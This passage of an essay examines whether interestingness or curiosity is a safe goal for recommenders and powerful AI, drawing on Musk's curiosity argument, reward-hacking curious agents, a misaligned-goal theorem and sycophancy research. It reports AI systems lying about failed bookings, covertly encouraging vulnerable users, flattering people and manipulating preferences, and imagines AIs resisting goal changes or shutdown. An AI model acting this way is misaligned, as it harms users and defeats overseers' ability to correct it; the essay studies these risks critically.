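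But this argument supports interestingness only when an experience interests the person who has it and changes how they see things. The usual formulas for novelty instead measure how far an item is from the person's history. The students who could switch between videos had more variety available but found the experience less meaningful. Richness is also at most one part of welfare, and nothing would stop a system that optimized for it alone from using up the time someone needs for sleep and friends.

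Companies could also use richness as an excuse, answering any evidence of unhappy users by saying that their lives are now more interesting. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure richness separately, for instance by asking people some months later whether something they watched had changed their outlook. The MovieLens survey by Kotkov and colleagues came close to doing this. Films that people hadn't expected to enjoy left them less satisfied but, by their own account, with broader tastes. MovieLens should recommend fewer of those films if only satisfaction matters, but it may be right to keep some of them if richness matters too.

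## Interestingness as the terminal goal of a powerful AI

A powerful AI that pursued only interestingness could be terrible for people, even though an interesting life may be part of a good one. The effect on people would depend largely on who is supposed to find things interesting. Suppose such an AI runs a town of 10,000 people.

If a powerful AI's goal is a world that interests the AI itself, it treats the residents as something to study. It keeps them for as long as it learns more from them than it would from other uses of the land and electricity. It may only observe them, or it may experiment on them, for example by closing the school to see how they respond.

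If the AI's goal is a world that interests *people*, it needs them alive and awake as an audience. It might supply mysteries, festivals and hard problems in mathematics. It might also start a feud between two neighbourhoods, particularly if it counts the interest of people watching from elsewhere. Or it could take the easier route of altering people's brains so that dull things, such as wallpaper, fascinate them.

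If a powerful AI's goal is a high score on a fixed measure of interestingness, a town's residents count only as far as they raise the score. For example, if the measure is surprisal, or how unpredictable something is, a town full of screens showing static would score higher than a town full of people.

None of these goals includes anyone's welfare. The goal of interesting people comes closest, because it at least requires people to exist.

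### Musk's argument from curiosity

Elon Musk has made the best-known case for an AI that finds the world interesting. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His reason was that to a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any person), "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

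*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critique by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Musk's two reasons for preferring curiosity to an explicit moral code. With such a code, programmers would have to decide whose morality to use. An AI that has learned what is good might also flip to the opposite, which people call the Waluigi effect, after the video-game character who is Luigi's evil counterpart.

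Alexander replies that OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism without turning it into a Nazi. Later evidence undermines this reply. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then sometimes generated praise for Nazis and statements that AIs should enslave humans. Alexander makes a better argument when he replies that if goals can flip, curiosity can flip too, and the AI might replace our cities with moon dust because moon dust is boring.

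In February 2026 Musk gave a longer version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starting from xAI's mission to understand the universe. He argues that understanding requires intelligence, so an AI with this mission will want more intelligence, and more kinds of it. It will also want to know what becomes of humanity, which it can't find out if humanity is gone. Musk doesn't expect people to control such an AI, and concedes that its good behaviour isn't guaranteed.

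Musk repeated the argument to the writer Walter Isaacson in an interview that aired in October. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says he suggested that a curious AI may prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to several planets. In December, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he gave a different reason to keep humans. He said civilisation needs us as a backup because we have proved reliable and digital superintelligence hasn't yet. That reason doesn't require us to be interesting, but it weakens the longer the machines work reliably.

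The argument from curiosity has four steps:

1. Developers give the AI curiosity as its goal.
2. A curious AI values whatever is interesting.
3. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
4. So the AI will preserve humanity.

It also relies on an unstated fifth step, that people will be well off if the AI preserves them.

### More interesting than what?

The third step is probably true, but it's too weak to support the fourth. An agent that maximises interestingness picks the most interesting option available, but Musk mostly compares humanity with rocks. Patel objects that we may be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn us into. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying people, a curious AI might want to replace them with sentient lizard-people.

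Musk replies that eliminating humanity would free up only enough material for a minuscule increase in the number of robots, and that the AI would lose everything it could have learned from watching us. Some arithmetic supports him, since Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and an AI that could use the rest would gain almost nothing by taking our share.

Musk weakened this reply by assuming that the extra robots would be identical. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why the AI wouldn't just make them different. But the reply can still hold if the robots vary, since a collector with a million different stamps doesn't burn an unusual one to make room for another.

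It works less well for the years before the AI can leave Earth, when our farms and power stations would be a large part of what it could use. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival.

The AI may not need living people to keep the information, either. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run low-detail simulations that need little computing power to learn the general principles of intelligent life. The best objection is that an AI that doesn't yet understand people can't know which details a simulation can safely leave out. People also keep doing new things, so a scan from 2030 would contain nothing from 2040. Both reasons to keep the originals weaken as the AI's understanding improves.

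The argument also conflates understanding the universe with observing the most interesting things in it, which Mowshowitz points out are different goals. If the AI wants to understand where humanity will go, the easiest future to predict is one in which humanity goes nowhere. Alexander similarly imagines an AI that empties the solar system because it wants to know the position of every atom in it.

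Schmidhuber's definition of interestingness avoids this problem because it rewards learning itself, and there is soon nothing left to learn from an empty solar system. Schmidhuber has also expressed a hope, much like Musk's, that advanced AIs will find life fascinating, along with the civilisation that produced them, at least as long as they don't fully understand it.

That condition is crucial under Schmidhuber's own theory, because a fully understood thing is boring. To stay interesting, we'd have to keep producing new *patterns* for the AI to discover, such as new institutions or styles of music. Human culture could perhaps do that for a very long time, but an AI that thought a million times faster than we do would spend nearly all of that time waiting for new patterns.

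Schmidhuber also expects AIs to be interested mostly in one another, as people are mostly interested in people, and finds this reassuring. Musk likewise told Isaacson that a superintelligence might care as little about controlling us as we do about managing chimpanzees in the forest. This reassurance is hard to combine with the hope that an AI will keep us because we interest it. An AI that finds us fascinating has a reason to keep us, but also a reason to interfere with us. If it finds us dull, it won't interfere for the sake of it, but it has no reason to build around us when we're in its way.

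### Preserving people and treating them well

Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander observes, and this rarely ends well for the fruit flies.

Musk's own example is chimpanzees, which people could exterminate but have given protected zones instead. Yet chimpanzees are endangered, and for decades researchers motivated by curiosity infected them with hepatitis and HIV because they resemble us so closely. Ethical concern and better alternatives ended most of that research.

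When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best humans could hope for, Musk answered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it to. If that worked, it would help a great deal. But this is a second goal that doesn't follow from curiosity, and an AI that had it wouldn't need to find us interesting. 虎嗅's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of the Isaacson interview, summarises Musk's aim as an AI that sees human civilisation as a high-value sample of evolution, but even good scientists, who look after their valuable samples, sometimes dissect them.

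Such an AI might find suffering interesting. Judging by novels and the news, people find conflict more gripping than contentment. Shin mentions "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them for entertainment or revenge.

A machine might not share our taste for drama, but curiosity could still lead it to make people suffer. Alexander suggests it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. An even split is roughly standard statistical practice, since it gives the most precise comparison when outcomes vary equally under both conditions. Concern for the people who would suffer keeps human researchers from running such an experiment, but an AI with no goal except curiosity wouldn't have that concern.

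The best reply is that misery is monotonous. Starving people mostly look for food, while people who are free and well fed write operas and found religions, so an AI that wanted variety would want most of us to be free and well fed. This is a decent argument against uniform torment, but it is compatible with plenty of torment in some places, and it counts equally against a world where everyone is content. The AI might also learn what it wanted to know about flourishing and move on. Alexander says scientists did this with rats when they built colonies of very happy ones, saw what happened, and went back to testing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

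### Agents that watch static

Engineers have already built small curious agents, and some of them were distracted by randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching situations they couldn't predict. This was often enough for an agent to get good at a video game without seeing the score. But when the researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel, agents took far longer to learn to reach the end of the maze, because the next channel was random and so always hard to predict.

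In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues then designed a reward for unfamiliar scenes that is much less sensitive to randomness. It worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most earlier agents had failed. But once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it kept jumping back and forth over a deadly rolling skull. The researchers suggest that this stayed rewarding because dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so they remained rare in the agent's experience. An AI that sought the same kind of novelty with real people might keep putting them in dangers they narrowly escape.

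Compression progress gives no reward for static, but an AI could exploit it in another way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, pointed this out in 2009, in the discussion after Schmidhuber presented the idea at a conference. The AI could build boxes that encrypt a simple pattern, such as a string of zeros, and later reveal the key. A million encrypted binary digits look random and take a million bits to describe until the key is revealed, after which a few hundred bits are enough. The AI gains nearly a million bits of "interestingness" and can start again with a new key.

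A person would soon get bored of such boxes, but the formula gives the AI no reason to, since every new key lets it compress data that it couldn't compress before. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similar weakness and give an enormous score to something we'd find very boring.

*OMNI: Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) replaces part of the formula with a language model's judgment. The researchers wanted an agent in a simulated world to keep choosing worthwhile new tasks to practise. Choosing tasks by learning progress alone led to trivial variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood after two. So they gave a language model a list of tasks the agent could already do and asked which others would be interesting. The agent then practised tasks that the model labelled interesting and that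 the agent was getting better at. It learned more than agents that picked tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

This probably works because language models learn from so much human writing that they can tell a third piece of wood is dull. But the judge only imitates human opinion. A powerful AI that tried to maximize the judge's score would look for whatever the judge overrates, much as Google's language model ended up predicting "cat" for everybody. A bad judgment in OMNI wastes some practice time in a game, but the same judge would have to be right about everything if its score were the terminal goal of a powerful AI.

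### Boredom as one value among many

Interest can still matter. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has almost every human value except our dislike of repetition. It would find the single best experience and replay it forever. Most people would consider that a terrible waste of the universe, which suggests that boredom protects something we care about. But an AI that cared only about avoiding repetition would be no better, because it wouldn't care whether anyone enjoyed the result.

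Yudkowsky also argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that we shouldn't expect an AI to develop our kind of boredom by itself. An agent with some other goal explores only to find out what works. Given ten slot machines, it tries each of them until it is confident which pays best, and then plays that one forever, whereas a person would eventually get bored and leave.

Human curiosity is also selective. Most of us would rather know why a colleague suddenly resigned than learn the melting point of tin, and a child who knows forty dinosaurs may be bored by history. An AI that shared our curiosity would need all of these preferences. They are so closely tied to our other values that giving the AI human values directly might be no harder than giving it our curiosity.

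The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses interestingness in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. He distinguishes feeling bored from doing something that really is boring. Technology might abolish the feeling, so that someone could be fascinated by the same wallpaper for a century. But if the interestingness of a life also depends on what the life contains, that century would still be lacking in interest. This kind of interestingness would also be harder to supply, because a civilisation that lasts long enough might run out of its most interesting discoveries.

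Bostrom's distinction is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to make the world interesting to people. If the goal is the feeling, changing people's brains is the easiest way to achieve it. If the goal is a world that deserves people's interest, someone has to define what deserves it, which gives the AI a fixed measure to exploit. Bostrom treats interestingness as one value among others, such as fulfilment and purpose, so he isn't proposing it as anyone's complete goal.

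### Whether developers could instil curiosity

So far I've assumed that developers can give an AI the goal they choose, but Alexander thinks they can't. They can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce the same behaviour. During training, an AI might pass every test of curiosity by uncovering lost Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune, while its actual goal was to learn about things that already exist. Once it was powerful, it might forbid people to have children because children would make things more complicated.

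Alexander grants that this is a problem for any goal, but suggests that curiosity is a particularly bad one to attempt. Companies can test whether an AI follows orders by giving it office work every day, but they would learn little from that work about what a curious AI would do with power. Goals slightly different from the good kind of curiosity may also be unusually nasty, since they include an interest in vivisection. The choice is also hard to undo. The owner of an obedient AI can tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop, but an AI with curiosity as its terminal goal has no reason to obey such an instruction.

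Musk told Patel that trying is better than not trying, and that reality is the best test, because an AI that deceives itself about physics will design rockets that blow up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the rocket and still lie to people about it, and that Soviet and Nazi physicists did excellent science. Musk said those physicists couldn't escape the systems they were in. That may excuse some of them, but it doesn't address Patel's point that skill at finding the truth can be used for almost any purpose.

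Musk's most promising suggestion is to build "debuggers" that trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their source, down to individual neurons. These tools would help whatever goal an AI is given. But if they could confirm that an AI is curious, they could presumably also confirm that it cares about people, and then there would be little reason to settle for curiosity. Musk would probably ask whose idea of caring developers should use, which is a fair question, but developers who choose curiosity are also choosing a goal on everyone else's behalf.

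## Whether the evidence from feeds carries over to a powerful AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, treats today's feeds as a warning about more powerful AI. In the book *Human Compatible*, he argues that an algorithm built to maximize clicks does best by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He says people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm pushes people towards extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and adds, "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." According to Computing's *Social media*, he repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures and said that these algorithms had been more successful than any dictator at changing what people take in.

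Zach Freitas-Groff quotes the passage from the book in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agrees that a sophisticated enough system would change people in this way but doubts that today's systems do.

Russell's argument is about clicks. Extending it to an AI that pursues interestingness takes five premises:

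1. Feeds pursue something close to interestingness.
2. Feeds harm the people who use them.
3. The harm comes from the ranking objective and not from something else about social media.
4. The harm grows as the system pursuing the objective becomes more powerful.
5. A powerful AI would stand to people roughly as a feed stands to its users.

### Do feeds harm people by pursuing interestingness?

Most feeds pursue engagement, which only partly overlaps with interestingness. But both objectives leave out welfare, and perhaps that omission makes an objective dangerous. If so, the evidence from feeds could still apply to a powerful AI that pursues interestingness.

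The harm is mostly small or uncertain. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt 0.060 SD better, and no trial of a different ranking has detected a change in overall wellbeing. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes as mixed, and criticizes almost every paper for defining them differently. Russell's claims about fascism and the future of NATO go far beyond what the experiments support.

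It's also hard to blame the objective alone. Narayanan describes a platform's effects as emerging from interactions among its design, its users and the people who post. He compares this to traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and engagement remained higher after it ended. Both the ranking objective and the well-meant campaign helped cause this. The same objective might therefore harm people on one platform and not on another.

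### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can get more clicks by finding out what someone already likes or by changing what they like. Planning such a change wouldn't help a system that predicts only the next click, though it may change people by accident. But some companies now use reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such a system could get more reward by showing someone an article they won't click on today if it makes them click more next week.

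In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a simulation in which this happens. Their recommender showed each simulated user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article shown raised the user's chance of clicking on later left-wing articles, up to 75%.

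The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on, and after that it collected clicks on articles from the user's own side. If a user had reached the 75% limit by halfway, this plan would have lost about two clicks and gained about five. The recommender used it on every user except the centrist.

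Kasirzadeh and Evans built their simulation so that opposing articles polarize people. The result shows that an algorithm will find and exploit such a weakness if it exists, but not that real people have it. When researchers cut the share of like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds by about a third, they detected no change in polarization.

Russell also co-authored a more cautious paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. They found that a reinforcement-learning recommender drove simulated users' tastes towards a single point, and that a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. They propose penalizing a recommender for the difference between such changes and how people's tastes would drift if they saw random recommendations. This worked in simulation, though it would also penalize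 a recommender that introduced someone to a lifelong love of opera. They write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Freitas-Groff argues that changing a person is hard, so any gain from doing it would be hard to distinguish from noise and tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. He adds that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel changes what they know about, which isn't the same as changing what they want. Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts could be an example of either kind of change. But Freitas-Groff's doubts are about current systems, and they apply less as systems get better at predicting people.

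### What more power does to an incomplete goal

The most precise argument that power makes the harm worse is a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). It concerns a machine whose goal includes some of the things people value but not others. These things compete for limited resources, and the machine keeps improving the world as measured by its goal.

Suppose the people of a town value interest and safety, which draw on the same resources and can't add up to more than 10. Each extra unit of interest is worth less to them than the one before:

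value to residents = 4 × √interest + safety

Negative safety means that people are in danger. An AI that cares only about interest takes the town down this table:

| Interest | Safety | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 25 | −15 | 5 |
| 100 | −90 | −50 |

At first the residents benefit, because the town was rather dull. But the AI doesn't stop at the second row, since it can always get a little more interest by giving up a little more safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a process like this settles down, everything the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. They also prove that, whatever level of value someone names, the machine will eventually push people below it if these conditions hold:

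- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for people. Diminishing returns can have this effect, as they do in the town.
- At least one of the omitted things can get bad enough.
- The goal never changes, and the machine pursues it as far as it can.

Without these conditions, an incomplete goal can be harmless. If safety in the town couldn't fall below 0, the AI would stop at an interest of 10, leaving the residents with a value of about 12.6, only slightly less than at the start. If extra interest never became less valuable, so that value were 2 × interest + safety, the last row would be worth 110, and the residents would benefit from the AI ignoring their safety.

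Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community wellbeing. Overall value eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of these the recommender's goal includes.

Real feeds don't meet the last condition, though, because engineers keep changing the goal. X revised its weights within months, and Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates can keep people safe if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the town, people who checked often enough could stop the AI at the second row, the best outcome available. Another remedy is to forbid the machine to alter anything its goal omits, but somebody would have to make sure the ban covered everything people value.

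A powerful AI with interestingness as its terminal goal fits the theorem much better than a feed does. It would have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, and it could push safety far lower than a website can. But the theorem has no timescale, so we can't use it to work out how much power is too much. Experiments on feeds measure what happens near the top of the table, where a stronger optimizer may even help. So even if feeds are harmless, that is no reason to expect a good outcome at the bottom of the table.

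### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots are a useful intermediate case because they write their own replies instead of selecting posts, and developers can train them directly on users' reactions. The usual worry is sycophancy, where chatbots flatter people and agree with them even when they're wrong. Approval also leaves out part of what is good for people, though it isn't interestingness either.

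OpenAI finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. Users seemed to like the model in A/B tests, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that people were also more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed to this behaviour, but it had made other changes at the same time, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval.

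*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial that trained a chatbot to get more "love" reactions to its messages. Moderate training raised these reactions by 9.7%. More aggressive training raised them by 28%, but the chatbot also began to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because people respond warmly to a goodbye. A feed built to maximize time spent would not develop this fault, so a feed's faults may be a poor guide to those of an AI with a different goal.

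*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found much worse behaviour in simulations. The researchers trained a small model on ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets but hit an error that the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. They then used another AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The model mostly stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the booking instead.

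In another setting, simulated users told the model about urges to do things like take drugs or steal. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy didn't change. The study shows how a system could look safe on average while badly harming a few people, but it can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers simulated all the users and designed the susceptible ones themselves.

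Studies of real people from 2026 found milder effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Stanford University reports that participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model's answers more and were more inclined to use it again. These findings concern people's intentions rather than how their lives went.

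Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that the AI might be undermining people's judgment, for instance by confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these signs.

### Does stronger training make models more sycophantic?

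It depends on what the reward favours. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard way to train models on human preferences, in which ideal training changes the chance of each answer like this:

new chance ∝ old chance × e^(pressure × reward)

Pressure is how strongly the training favours high rewards. If correcting users earns higher rewards than flattering them, stronger training makes a model less sycophantic, so power isn't harmful in itself. But the effect can reverse as the pressure rises. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and half correct them. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Most flattering answers earn 0, but one in a hundred is so charming that it earns 5. With a pressure of 0.5, the share of flattering answers falls from 50% to 40%. With a pressure of 2, it rises to 97%, because the training now heavily favours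 the few answers that earn 5. A company that had tested only the lower pressure would have wrongly concluded that its reward prevents flattery.

It's less clear that sycophancy comes from the reward. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was there before the models were trained on preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models learn to defer to a claim in the question during their initial training on ordinary text. A separate habit, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, arises in later training.

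Both studies are evidence that the objective is not to blame for everything. But neither examined a system trained on its own users' ratings. OpenAI had added that kind of training, and it is the kind that most resembles a feed learning from clicks.

### How a powerful AI would differ from a feed

The evidence from feeds probably understates the danger of a powerful AI in several ways. A feed mostly selects from what people have posted, while a powerful AI could write lies itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over a simulated social media audience. They found 188.6% more disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement, even though they had told the models to be truthful. The size of the increase may differ with a human audience.

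A powerful AI could also change people's circumstances, whereas a feed changes little beyond what is on the screen. If the AI's goal were to interest people, and people in a town spent their evenings at football practice, it could close the sports hall so that they had more time for what it offered.

People can also leave a feed. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a model in which people who respond to a recommender by using it less can end up better off than people who accept whatever it shows them. Leaving is harder when all one's friends stay, as the students with TikTok found, but it remains possible. Companies also answer to advertisers, courts and their own staff, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. But an AI that controlled a town's power supply and communications could prevent people from leaving or switching it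 off.

Other differences suggest that evidence from feeds could instead overstate the harm from a powerful AI. Feeds compete for people's time because companies profit from it, and many of the feared harms, such as lost sleep and arguments with strangers, come from that competition. An AI that wanted only to satisfy its *own* interest might study distant galaxies and gain nothing from keeping people awake. It could still take resources that people need, but experiments on feeds provide no evidence about that. Those experiments are most relevant to an AI whose goal is to interest people.

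A powerful AI would understand people far better than a feed does, and could probably tell whether someone valued an hour or regretted it. But it would act on this knowledge only if its goal gave it a reason to, and an AI whose goal was to hold people's attention could use the same understanding to find what they can't resist.

### Small effects on large numbers of people

Suppose a feed lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.03 SD, which is half the benefit of leaving Facebook and too small for anyone to notice. If wellbeing follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 22.75 million people in every billion start out more than two SD below the average. After the shift, about 24.42 million are below the original line, so the feed has pushed nearly 1.7 million more people per billion into very low wellbeing.

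The figure depends on everyone losing the same amount. If the whole loss fell on 2% of people, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, each of them would lose 1.5 SD. The average would still fall by 0.03 SD, but about 5.7 million more people per billion would cross the line. An experiment that reports only the average would give the same result in both cases.

Even the larger figure doesn't predict what a more powerful system would do. It comes from multiplying an effect by a number of people, but a more powerful system would change the effect itself. Nobody has measured how harm to users varies with an optimizer's power, so there's no basis for doubling 0.03 SD for an AI that is twice as capable, or for assuming that the effect would be of the same kind. The 0.03 SD is the effect of a company reordering posts for people who can close the app, and a stronger system might find a more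 effective method than reordering posts.
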